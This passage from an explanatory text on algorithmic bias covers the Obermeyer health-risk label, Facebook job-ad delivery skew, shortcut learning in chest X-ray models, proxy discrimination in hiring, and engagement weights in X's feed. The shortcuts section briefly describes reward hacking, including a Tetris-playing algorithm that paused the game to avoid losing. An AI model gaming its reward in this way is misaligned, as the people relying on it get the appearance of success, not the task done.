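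Doctors caught very little of the problem, although the hospital showed them the patients' records and asked for their judgement. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores, at the rates at which it enrolled them, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). If it had instead taken the patients with the worst predicted health from each band, the figure would have been 26.9%.

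After the program's manufacturer learned of the bias, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the training data, inputs and training procedure the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was a test on one measure, and using a better label in the commercial product was still only a plan in 2019.

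### Why better prediction of the proxy does not help

As the hiring tool showed, more data cannot remove a bias that comes from the label. It can even make the bias worse when the label is cost. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions, and proper treatment would cost $8,000 a year for either of them. One gets that treatment. The other struggles to get appointments and costs only $6,200. A crude program that uses only the number of conditions predicts the average, $7,100, for both, and correctly ranks them equally. If the program also uses last year's bills and the patients' home addresses, it can predict $8,000 for one and $6,200 for the other. Its error on cost falls to zero, but the second patient now ranks below the first. Measured against the $8,000 of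 treatment each patient needs, the program's average squared error doubles.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general version of this. Take a model that predicts a proxy as well as its inputs allow, and give it some extra inputs. Its average squared error on the true outcome changes by

V − 2C,

where V is the variance that the extra inputs add to the predictions among people who looked identical before, and C is the covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome among those same people. V is never negative. So the extra inputs help only if they move the predictions in the direction of the truth, and by enough that C is more than half of V. In the example the two patients have the same need, which makes C zero, and the squared error rises by the whole of V (900², or 810,000). If a label differs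 from the truth only by independent noise, extra information does generally help. The trouble comes when something other than need affects the label.

The same thing can happen in criminal justice. If two people have identical arrest records but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrests will therefore improve its predictions of arrests but, if neighbourhood has little effect on crime itself, worsen its predictions of crime.

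Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on artificial patient records that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the real ones. They trained two models to predict cost. One had 128 inputs describing the patient's current health, and the other had 22 more, covering past spending and demographic details such as race. However many patients the scheme enrolled, the model with fewer inputs found more of those who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also enrolled more Black patients. A hospital that has to use cost as its label can reduce the harm by withholding some inputs from the model, but choosing which ones requires a theory of how the costs arose.

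### Was cost a legitimate aim?

The manufacturer had practical reasons for choosing to predict cost. Care management schemes are partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used programs, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Cost is also convenient to use. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer called it a very efficient summary of a person's needs, available in many datasets without any cleaning. Obermeyer's paper did not name the program, but the press identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. According to NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

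Even if all of that is true, it doesn't justify the label. These schemes save money by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about money should therefore have predicted avoidable costs. As the table above shows, doing so would have captured more of those costs (21.5% against 18.7%) and raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. Even the program that predicted chronic conditions instead of costs captured 18.2% of avoidable costs, almost as much as the program trained on total costs, so there is very little conflict between saving money and fairness in these data.

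Total cost is a good label for some purposes, such as forecasting an insurer's bills for next year. The mistake was to use the same prediction to decide which patients get a nurse.

A more serious objection to all three labels is that they don't measure how much each patient would benefit from the scheme. The sickest patients are not always the ones whom extra care helps most. Obermeyer and colleagues adopted the health systems' assumption that patients with greater need benefit more. Their results show that cost is a biased measure of need, but not that the number of chronic conditions is a good measure of benefit.

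### What has happened since

Regulators reacted quickly. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes a letter of 25 October 2019 in which New York State's financial regulator and its health commissioner told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it.

The publicity also led other organisations to ask Obermeyer's team to check their tools. In a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer said that the team had worked with several private and government insurers, and that the programs predicting cost in those settings "were all biased". Obermeyer was less definite about the repairs, saying that they had worked there too or that one would expect them to. Most of these organisations did not have a list of the algorithms they were using.

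Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, draw on work with dozens of such partners. They separate label-choice bias from cases where a tool aims at the right thing and misses it for some people. Pulse oximeters, for example, do try to measure oxygen in the blood, but they perform worse on Black patients, probably because their makers calibrated them mainly on White ones. In the team's experience, tools that aim at the wrong thing are far more common. That is an impression from organisations that chose to work with them, not a survey, but their examples are varied:

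- Emergency departments decide who needs urgent attention partly by predicting how many resources each patient will use, and resource use varies with race and insurance. At one large hospital, the existing method was much better at catching critical conditions in White patients than in Black ones.
- Clinics want to know who will choose not to turn up, but their records of missed appointments include people who could not get there.
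- Programs meant to predict new disease often predict the appearance of a billing code for it, which also depends on the doctor and on the hospital's billing habits.
- Doctors judge arthritis of the knee by a scale that misses some causes of pain.

The scale for grading knee X-rays shows that a label can leave out important information. Researchers developed it by working with English coal miners in the 1940s and 1950s. Black patients report more pain than White patients whose X-rays have the same grade. Obermeyer and other researchers used the same X-rays to train a model to predict the pain that patients reported. The model explained pain better than the radiologists' grades did for everybody, and the improvement was especially large for Black patients. So the X-rays showed some causes of pain that the grades missed.

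The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British system for detecting welfare fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the Department for Work and Pensions used inaccurate claims, including honest mistakes, as its proxy. Independent investigations later found that the system's errors were unevenly distributed by age, disability and other characteristics.

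Coston proposes testing whether tools like these predict an acceptable outcome better than they predict something they should not, such as an applicant's race or sex. On data from an admissions process, the test showed that the model predicted the acceptable outcome better than it predicted sex, but could not establish the same for race. Failing the test is inconclusive, because it is designed to avoid passing bad models and will sometimes fail good ones.

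In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original health data using the artificial records. They converted the program's cost scores into predicted numbers of chronic conditions. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, almost exactly the actual 1.36. But they were too low by 0.78 among patients with high blood pressure and a long list of earlier conditions, about a third of the total, and too high for healthier patients.

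Black patients were more likely than White patients to be in that sick third (49% against 33%), where the score ran too low for both races. Within that third, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. Better predictions for very sick people would help with the first problem even if nobody looked at race. The second calls for a different response, because it is the kind of gap that unequal spending on equally sick patients would produce.

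Modenesi and colleagues then compared two simple models that differed only in their label. Over all patients, the racial gap was 0.47 conditions smaller with the illness label than with the cost label, leaving a gap of 0.13. The model with the cost label also overestimated women's number of conditions by 0.73 more than men's, and using the illness label removed this gap. One label can therefore disadvantage both Black patients and men. Because the records are artificial, the exact figures describe the released data and not the hospital's patients, but the agreement with the 2019 experiment is reassuring.

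### A small gap and a high threshold

How much a biased label matters depends on how selective the decision is. Suppose two groups are the same size and have identical needs. Their proxy scores are normally distributed with the same spread, but the second group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower, perhaps because its members get less care for the same illness. Everyone who scores above a single threshold is selected.

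| First group selected | Second group selected | Second group's rate as a share of the first's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| 3% | 1.46% | 0.49 |
| 0.135% | 0.048% | 0.36 |

The error in the proxy is the same in every row. What changes is the shape of the curve at the threshold. A normal distribution falls away slowly near its middle and very steeply further out, so a small sideways shift removes a larger fraction of the people who remain. If the threshold is t standard deviations above the first group's average, then for each person in the first group who scores exactly t, the second group has

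e^(−0.3t − 0.045)

people with that score. This is 0.96 when t is 0, 0.54 when t is 1.88 (the 3% threshold) and 0.39 when t is 3.

An audit could easily miss the change. The difference between the two selection rates shrinks from 11.8 percentage points to 1.5 and then to less than 0.1, so an audit that reports only differences would record an improvement. Only the ratio of the rates shows that the second group's chance of selection, relative to the first group's, has fallen from three quarters to about a third.

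The top row corresponds to a doctor who chooses half of a small list of patients, and the bottom row to a company that uses software to score every applicant in the country and interviews one in 700. Automated scoring makes it practical to be that selective, so a bias that was tolerable before automation can become severe afterwards, even if the measure stays the same.

The pattern depends on the two groups' scores having the same spread. As the earlier example of noisy ratings showed, stricter selection favours a group whose scores vary more. If the second group's scores in this example were 10% more spread out, both groups would have the same selection rate at the strictest threshold. The selection would still be unsound, because the extra members of the second group would be selected because of noise.

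### When the objective ignores who is served

The health program mismeasured need, but an advertising system can treat groups unequally even when its measurements are accurate, because its objective does not specify who should see an ad.

Advertisers on Facebook choose a target audience, and the platform decides which people in that audience see the ad. It runs an auction each time it has an ad space to fill. For each ad, it multiplies the advertiser's bid by the estimated probability that the user will respond as the advertiser wants, such as by clicking, and adds a score for the ad's quality. It then shows the ad with the highest total.

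Suppose that a company bids $2 a click for a job ad aimed at everyone, and that men and women each have a 1.5% chance of clicking. The bid works out to 3 cents per view for both. If other advertisers offer 2 cents for a view by a man and 4 cents for a view by a woman, only men will see the job ad. Now suppose that the others offer 2.5 cents for everyone, but the platform predicts a click rate of 1.5% for men and 1% for women. The company's bid then works out to 3 cents per view for men and 2 cents for women, so again only men see the ad. Real auctions produce less extreme results, because bids and predictions vary from person to person, but either prices or predictions can skew an audience that the advertiser wanted to be balanced. This is similar to the theorem on omitted attributes, though milder, because the auction places no value on a balanced audience and the system sacrifices balance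 whenever that raises the total value.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries, and asked Facebook to show it to men and women alike. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so lower interest among women doesn't explain the gap. The gap is consistent with a price effect. Advertisers value young women as an audience and bid up the price of reaching them, so a system that tries to get the most out of a fixed budget will buy more of the cheaper views. The researchers found a similar pattern of prices on other large platforms.

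Discrimination did not require prejudice in this case. Fewer women heard about the careers, even though neither the advertiser nor Facebook had to hold any view about women and engineering, and the other advertisers were competing for women's attention.

In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether predicted response affects who sees an ad. They bought sets of ads with the same target audience and budget, ran them at the same time, and changed only the content. Facebook reports the location of the people who see an ad, but not their race. So they used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to build audiences in which Black and white voters lived in different regions.

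In the most extreme cases, ads for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and ads for jobs with taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Ads with the smallest budgets reached a higher proportion of men, as would be expected from Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation.

Ali and colleagues tested whether the platform itself caused the skew or merely followed users who clicked on some ads and ignored others. They made stereotypically male and female pictures almost completely transparent, so that a person saw a blank space but software could still read the image. These ads reached nearly the same skewed audiences as the visible versions, so the platform must have been classifying the pictures automatically and predicting who would respond.

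*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) compared ads for pairs of jobs with similar requirements but different workforces, to test whether matching jobs to qualified people could explain gender skew in ad delivery. For instance, Domino's and Instacart both advertise for delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's are more often women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to relatively more men and the Instacart ad to relatively more women, a difference that qualifications cannot explain. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which shows that an advertising business can run without it.

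### Settlements and rulings on Meta's ads

In the first legal settlement, reached with civil rights groups in March 2019, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. The settlement did not address the auction, and in Ali and colleagues' experiments the skew appeared even when the advertiser had not narrowed the audience in any of those ways.

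A settlement with the US Department of Justice in June 2022 went further by requiring Meta to change how it delivers housing ads. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most that the Fair Housing Act allowed but trivial for a company of its size. It built what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which compares the estimated sex and race of the people who have seen an ad with those of the whole eligible audience, and adjusts the bidding to bring the two closer together. In effect, the objective now includes sex and race, which it had left out. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of ads with more than 300 views when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by race. The agreement was due to run until June 2026.

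Those targets are themselves proxies. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana et al., 2025) points out that the targets count views instead of people, and that a platform can meet them by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group instead of to more people in the other. In experiments with real ads, the system narrowed the differences but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a housing ad reached fewer people for the same budget. The settlement made the audience more balanced, as intended, but the size of the audience also matters to people looking for a home.

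In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, calling it indirect discrimination. Neither equality body can compel Meta to change its system, but both treated the skew as the platform's responsibility even when the advertiser had not asked for it. Researchers had also attributed the skew to the platform, based on experiments since 2019.

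## Shortcuts: bias from the cues a model learns to use

A model can predict the right thing from the wrong evidence. This differs from the health program, which predicted the wrong thing, and the ad auction, which left something out of its objective. A *shortcut* is a cue that works on the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) identifies shortcuts by where they fail. A rule based on a shortcut does well on new examples from the same source as the training data but badly on examples from elsewhere.

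Their simplest demonstration used small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. People would tell them apart by shape, but a standard neural network learned to use position. It easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once the shapes moved. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons were smaller, so nothing in those pictures indicated that shape was the right rule.

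### Why training favours the easy cue

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a medical example. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and in a large public collection of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), many of the images labelled as collapsed lungs also show a tube. A model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, which can be harder to see.

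Suppose 500 of 1,000 training X-rays show a collapsed lung, and a tube is visible in 450 of those but in only 10 of the other 500. The rule "a tube means a collapsed lung" is then right 94% of the time. Image classifiers usually train with a loss called cross-entropy, which makes each example push the model's output in proportion to the gap between the correct answer (1 or 0) and the predicted probability. An untrained model predicts about 0.5, so each collapsed lung pushes with a strength of 0.5. Once the model has learned to rely on the tube, it predicts about 0.98 for the 450 collapsed lungs with a tube, and the push from each drops to 0.02. Only the 50 collapsed lungs without a tube still push the model strongly towards learning what a collapsed lung looks like.

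This is why, as Geirhos and colleagues put it, cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. The loss measures only whether the answer was right, not how the model reached it. Ten times as many X-rays from the same hospital would not help, because the chest tube would predict a collapsed lung just as well in the larger set. But in an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated, the model would miss most collapsed lungs.

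A wrong label or reward hacking could also make the program miss untreated patients. If the hospital had taken its labels from bills for inserting chest tubes, untreated patients would have been labelled healthy, and a program that predicted the labels perfectly would still have missed them. If the program had earned a point whenever a radiologist confirmed one of its alarms, training could have led it to flag only patients with tubes, whose collapsed lungs are easy to confirm, and to miss the untreated patients it was meant to find.

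A test on untreated patients distinguishes a shortcut from the other explanations. A model that relies on a shortcut scores badly on the test, even by the measure it was trained on, because the labels are correct and its predictions are wrong. A model trained on the billing label or rewarded for confirmed alarms still scores well, because the measure itself is at fault. Fixing a shortcut requires training cases in which the cue appears without the diagnosis or the diagnosis without the cue, while the other faults require a new label or a new reward. Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as a kind of shortcut, citing an algorithm that paused a game of Tetris so that it could never lose. The two are similar, but a developer who treats them as the same may collect more X-rays when the problem is the billing label.

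### Hospital marks on X-rays

Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. The 158,323 X-rays came from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

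A network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also scored lower when tested on each hospital separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH. In about 74% of the possible pairs in the combined test, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it from the NIH, so knowing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. In nearly all the other pairs, both patients came from the same hospital, and guessing would rank half of those correctly. Together, these pairs give a score of about 0.86. The researchers confirmed that ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, scored 0.861.

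A separate network correctly identified which hospital an X-ray came from for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left and right, but most other parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

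| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the model scored on data from the hospitals it was trained on, and the lower it scored in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is uncertain, though the scores for all four unbalanced sets were below the score for the balanced one. The original combined model scored higher in Indiana than models trained on the NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), so the experiment does not show that hospitals should avoid pooling their data. The combined model may still have been the best of the three, even though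 its score on data from its own hospitals was misleading.

Training at a single hospital does not remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart without error. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A model that used the scanner as a cue would therefore give emergency patients lower pneumonia scores than ward patients with the same lungs. If poorer patients more often come in through the emergency department, the model would also be biased against them.

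### Race, sex and age in X-ray models

Networks can also detect a patient's race, sex and age from an X-ray. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that they did so better than three experienced radiologists on a set of 480 X-rays. Race could therefore act as a shortcut, just as a metal marker can. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that encode such traits more strongly also make less fair diagnoses.

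They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. To measure how much a model encoded a trait, they froze the trained network and fitted a new final layer to predict the trait from the network's internal features. They then compared error rates between groups, concentrating on errors that leave a sick patient undiagnosed. These rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults.

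Among models trained in the ordinary way, those that encoded demographic information more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for race and sex combined in recognising a healthy X-ray, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. Methods for removing the demographic information closed much of the gap at the Boston hospital with little loss of AUC. In recognising healthy X-rays, however, fairer error rates went with worse calibration between groups, as one would expect from the theorem on risk scores.

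Fairness in Boston poorly predicted fairness elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and trait, the models that were fairer in Boston were less fair on data from other hospitals. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to fairer results at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. These results would be expected if some models relied on links between demographics and disease that held only locally.

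The main objection is that a model may encode a trait without using it, and a correlation across models, however strong, cannot settle whether it does. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, so the diagnostic training had apparently added little to the encoding. The earlier work also found that gaps in diagnosis between Black and other patients tended to disappear after adjusting for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

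A better test is to erase the information and see what changes. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) took the features that two existing image networks extract from X-rays, removed whatever a linear model could use to predict sex, race or age, and trained new diagnostic models on the result. With the first network, the rate at which the models classified sick patients as healthy was 16.7 percentage points higher for people under 40 than for the largest age group before erasure, and 5.4 points higher after. With the second, the gap fell only from 13.6 points to 10.1. AUC dropped by 0.01 to 0.02. The smaller gaps show that the models had been using age, or something closely tied to it. The evidence on race is weaker, because the gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 points to 4.4 with the first network, a change that could be due to chance, and hardly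 changed with the second. Erasure was also incomplete, since a more flexible model could still predict sex from the second network's features almost perfectly.

The largest recent study looks at the kind of error instead of its source. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared groups in 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public networks. Within each of the two hospitals that record race, none of the 117 models ranked patients significantly better for one race than for another. But when a single cut-off score applied to everyone, false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at the Boston hospital, typically by 12 per 100 healthy X-rays, and in 54 models at Stanford, typically by 6. (In 40 models, ranking did seem to differ by race when the researchers pooled the hospitals. Hospital differences had passed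 for racial ones, much as they had passed for pneumonia.)

Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically raised false alarms on 13% of healthy X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from White patients. But they also caught only 50% of real findings in the Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in the White patients. The models seem to give Hispanic patients lower scores whether or not they have a finding, so their lower false-alarm rate did not mean better care.

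A racial shortcut would produce this result if it lowered every score in a group by the same amount, but so would a model that correctly accounted for a lower rate of disease, like the calibrated hiring tool with unequal error rates. The study makes it less likely that the racial gap in false alarms comes from what the underlying network learned beforehand. Features from a network with random weights produced about the same gap (9.3 points) as the public networks did (9.2), and pretraining on racially balanced data did not shrink it (9.6). There may also be differences in ranking that the study was too small to detect. In Boston, the typical difference in AUC between races was 0.060, and it would have had to reach about 0.082 to be distinguishable from chance.

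Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can change a patient's stated race and sex and leave the rest of the case alone. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* did this with 286 cases and three models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which newer models have since replaced. With basic prompts, accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons, and the differences disproportionately affected Black patients. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, there were no significant differences. The models were therefore using the stated race or sex under at least some prompts.

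### How a model rebuilds a trait that someone removed

Deleting race or sex from the data often fails to prevent *proxy discrimination*, which is unequal treatment through features that stand in for a protected trait. These features are also known as "proxies", but we call them *stand-ins* here to distinguish them from the proxy that a system learns to predict.

Suppose the company whose managers rate women half a point too low deletes sex from its records. Hints remain in the résumés, such as the name of a college, a sport or a career break, and the model still picks them up because they help it predict the biased ratings. If men and women with the same résumé do equally good work, the prediction with the lowest error is the average quality for that résumé minus

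0.5 × the probability that the résumé belongs to a woman.

The training program never has to calculate this probability, only to find that certain words go with lower ratings.

How much of the managers' bias reaches the model's scores depends on how accurately the hints reveal an applicant's sex. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers and are equally good, and each résumé is one of two kinds, one mostly from women and the other mostly from men. If a is the share of applicants whose sex could be guessed correctly from the kind of résumé, the average gap between men's and women's scores is 0.5 × (2a − 1)².

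| Sex guessed correctly | Gap between equally good men and women |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 points |
| 80% | 0.18 points |
| 90% | 0.32 points |
| 99% | 0.48 points |

The square appears because a weak hint dilutes the bias twice. Men's fair ratings partly mask the penalty in the training data, and the model later applies some of the penalty to men. In the top row, everyone loses a quarter of a point, so the ranking doesn't change.

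The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Geirhos and colleagues recount that it learned from past human decisions and came to favour men. Removing applicants' names would not have solved the problem, because the model could infer sex from other details, such as the names of women's colleges.

They give this as an example of shortcut learning, but that explains only part of the problem. A pure shortcut fails when the data change, whereas a tool like Amazon's could keep predicting recruiters' decisions very well wherever recruiters shared the same bias. The bias was already in the labels, and the model reproduced it in its scores by using stand-ins for gender. If the model had learned from unbiased decisions, the name of a women's college would have been of little use in predicting them, unless it was also related to the applicant's ability.

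### When strong stand-ins make biased labels worse

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this combination by deliberately adding bias to seven datasets common in fairness research. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones in the training data but not in the test data. The models never received the protected trait as an input. To measure how well the remaining features could stand in for the trait, they trained a second model to predict it from those features and recorded that model's AUC.

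The table shows how much more often the models recognised people with good outcomes in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. For the X-rays, a "good" outcome means a diagnosis, because that leads to treatment.

| Dataset and trait | Strength of stand-ins (AUC) | Gap, no labels switched | Gap, 20% switched | Gap, all switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
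| Census income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Loan applications, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Census employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Where the stand-ins were strong, switching a fifth of the labels opened a clear gap. In the last two rows, even switching every good outcome in the disadvantaged group had no statistically significant effect on the gap. These datasets differ in many other ways, so the researchers also removed the features most closely linked to the trait, one at a time, from the census income and employment data. The gap then grew more slowly as they switched more labels.

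When the stand-ins were weak, the false labels affected both groups. In the employment, COMPAS and loan data, they made the models worse at recognising good outcomes in the advantaged group as well, because the models had little information to tell the groups apart. The top row of the résumé example shows the same effect.

The experiment also weakens the case for a popular remedy, adding more data from disadvantaged groups. Leaving the disadvantaged group out of training usually changed the gap very little. When a fifth of the group's good outcomes were mislabelled, leaving it out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, though most of these differences were within the variation between runs. Ceccon and colleagues warn against taking this as a reason to neglect inclusion. They advise checking the labels before adding more people to the training set, and keeping scarce, carefully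 labelled data for testing.

### Features that are both useful and unfair

Women's colleges are an easy case, because their names would predict low ratings mainly through the managers' bias. Many features carry real information about the task as well. Suppose that a recent career break lowers a recruit's first-year performance by 0.2 points on average. Women make up 80% of applicants with a break and 40% of those without one, and managers still rate women half a point too low. A model that can see breaks but not sex will learn a penalty of

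0.2 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.4 points.

Half of this reflects performance and half the managers' bias against women, which now also falls on men who took a break.

The argument for keeping the feature is that dropping it also discards the half of its signal that is real. The company would then overrate applicants who had taken a break, at the expense of everyone else. In medicine, dropping such a feature can be dangerous. Yang and colleagues point out that sex is a direct cause of some diseases, including breast cancer, so a model should rely on it as much as the true causal effect justifies. They also warn that forcing error rates to be equal across groups can make a model worse for every group.

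One objection is that the company sees only the total penalty of 0.4, and nothing in its records shows how much of it is deserved. Ceccon and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell distorted data from accurate data about groups that really differ. The deserved part may also change. In the X-ray tasks, race may affect disease indirectly, for example through poverty, and that link varies between places and over time, so a cue that is informative in one hospital can be a misleading shortcut in another. Even with better data, an applicant whose own break did no harm would still be penalised for the average effect of breaks.

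One compromise is to include sex during training and then give every applicant the same value for it when calculating scores. In the example, the model would attribute half a point to sex and 0.2 to the break, and the scores would use only the 0.2. But the company would have to collect data on sex, which it wanted to keep out. The method also works only if the managers' only prejudice is a fixed penalty for women. If they also mark people down for career breaks themselves, that penalty stays in the score and looks like useful information about the applicant.

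Anyone who wants to keep such a feature therefore needs evidence from a source other than the suspect label that the feature affects the target. There is plenty of evidence that sex affects the risk of breast cancer. To show that career breaks affect how well people work, the company would need some record of the work itself, such as output or errors, that the managers did not write.

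## Engagement as a measure of what users want

A social media platform has even less independent evidence than the hiring company. It would like to know whether a post was worth a user's time, but it records almost nothing that shows this. It does record enormous amounts of *engagement*: clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent looking. *Engagement-based ranking* orders content by predictions of this behaviour, treating it as evidence of what people want. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a *revealed preference*, and one that people report when asked a *stated preference*.

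### How a feed puts posts in order

X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces what that code did, as of August 2026, when a user opened the app. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts that the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model makes about sixty predictions about this particular user, such as the probability of a like, a reply or a report. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

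score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

It then adjusts the scores, for instance by multiplying the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It keeps the top 50 posts and shows 35 of them, roughly in order of score.

The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at X choose the weights. Even if the model predicted every reply correctly, somebody would still have to decide how much a reply should count.

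That decision has changed several times. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gives the weights from the first release in March 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists their replacements, and The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists the weights from August 2026.

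| Predicted action | First weights, 2023 | Revised weights, 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 | 5 |

These weights multiply the probabilities that a single viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people have done. A predicted report had a weight of −234 in the August code, but this does not mean that one report cancels out 468 likes, as some people concluded. Rare actions also need large weights to have any effect, because their probabilities are tiny.

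Suppose two posts compete for a place in a user's feed. The first explains a change in the law that affects the user's work. The second is an insulting remark by a politician the user dislikes. If asked the next day, the user would say they wanted more posts like the first and none like the second. This example uses invented probabilities and X's actual weights.

| | Explanation | Insult |
|---|---|---|
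| Chance of a like | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of a repost | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 4% |
| Score, first 2023 weights | 0.21 | 1.09 |
| Score, revised 2023 weights | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Score, August 2026 weights | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The insult scores highest every time, although its lead shrinks from about five to one to about two to one. With the August weights, it would score highest even if it came from a stranger, because 0.75 × 0.21 is still 0.16. This can happen even if every prediction is right, because the user is likely to reply and the formula has no term for what the user would say about the insult the next day.

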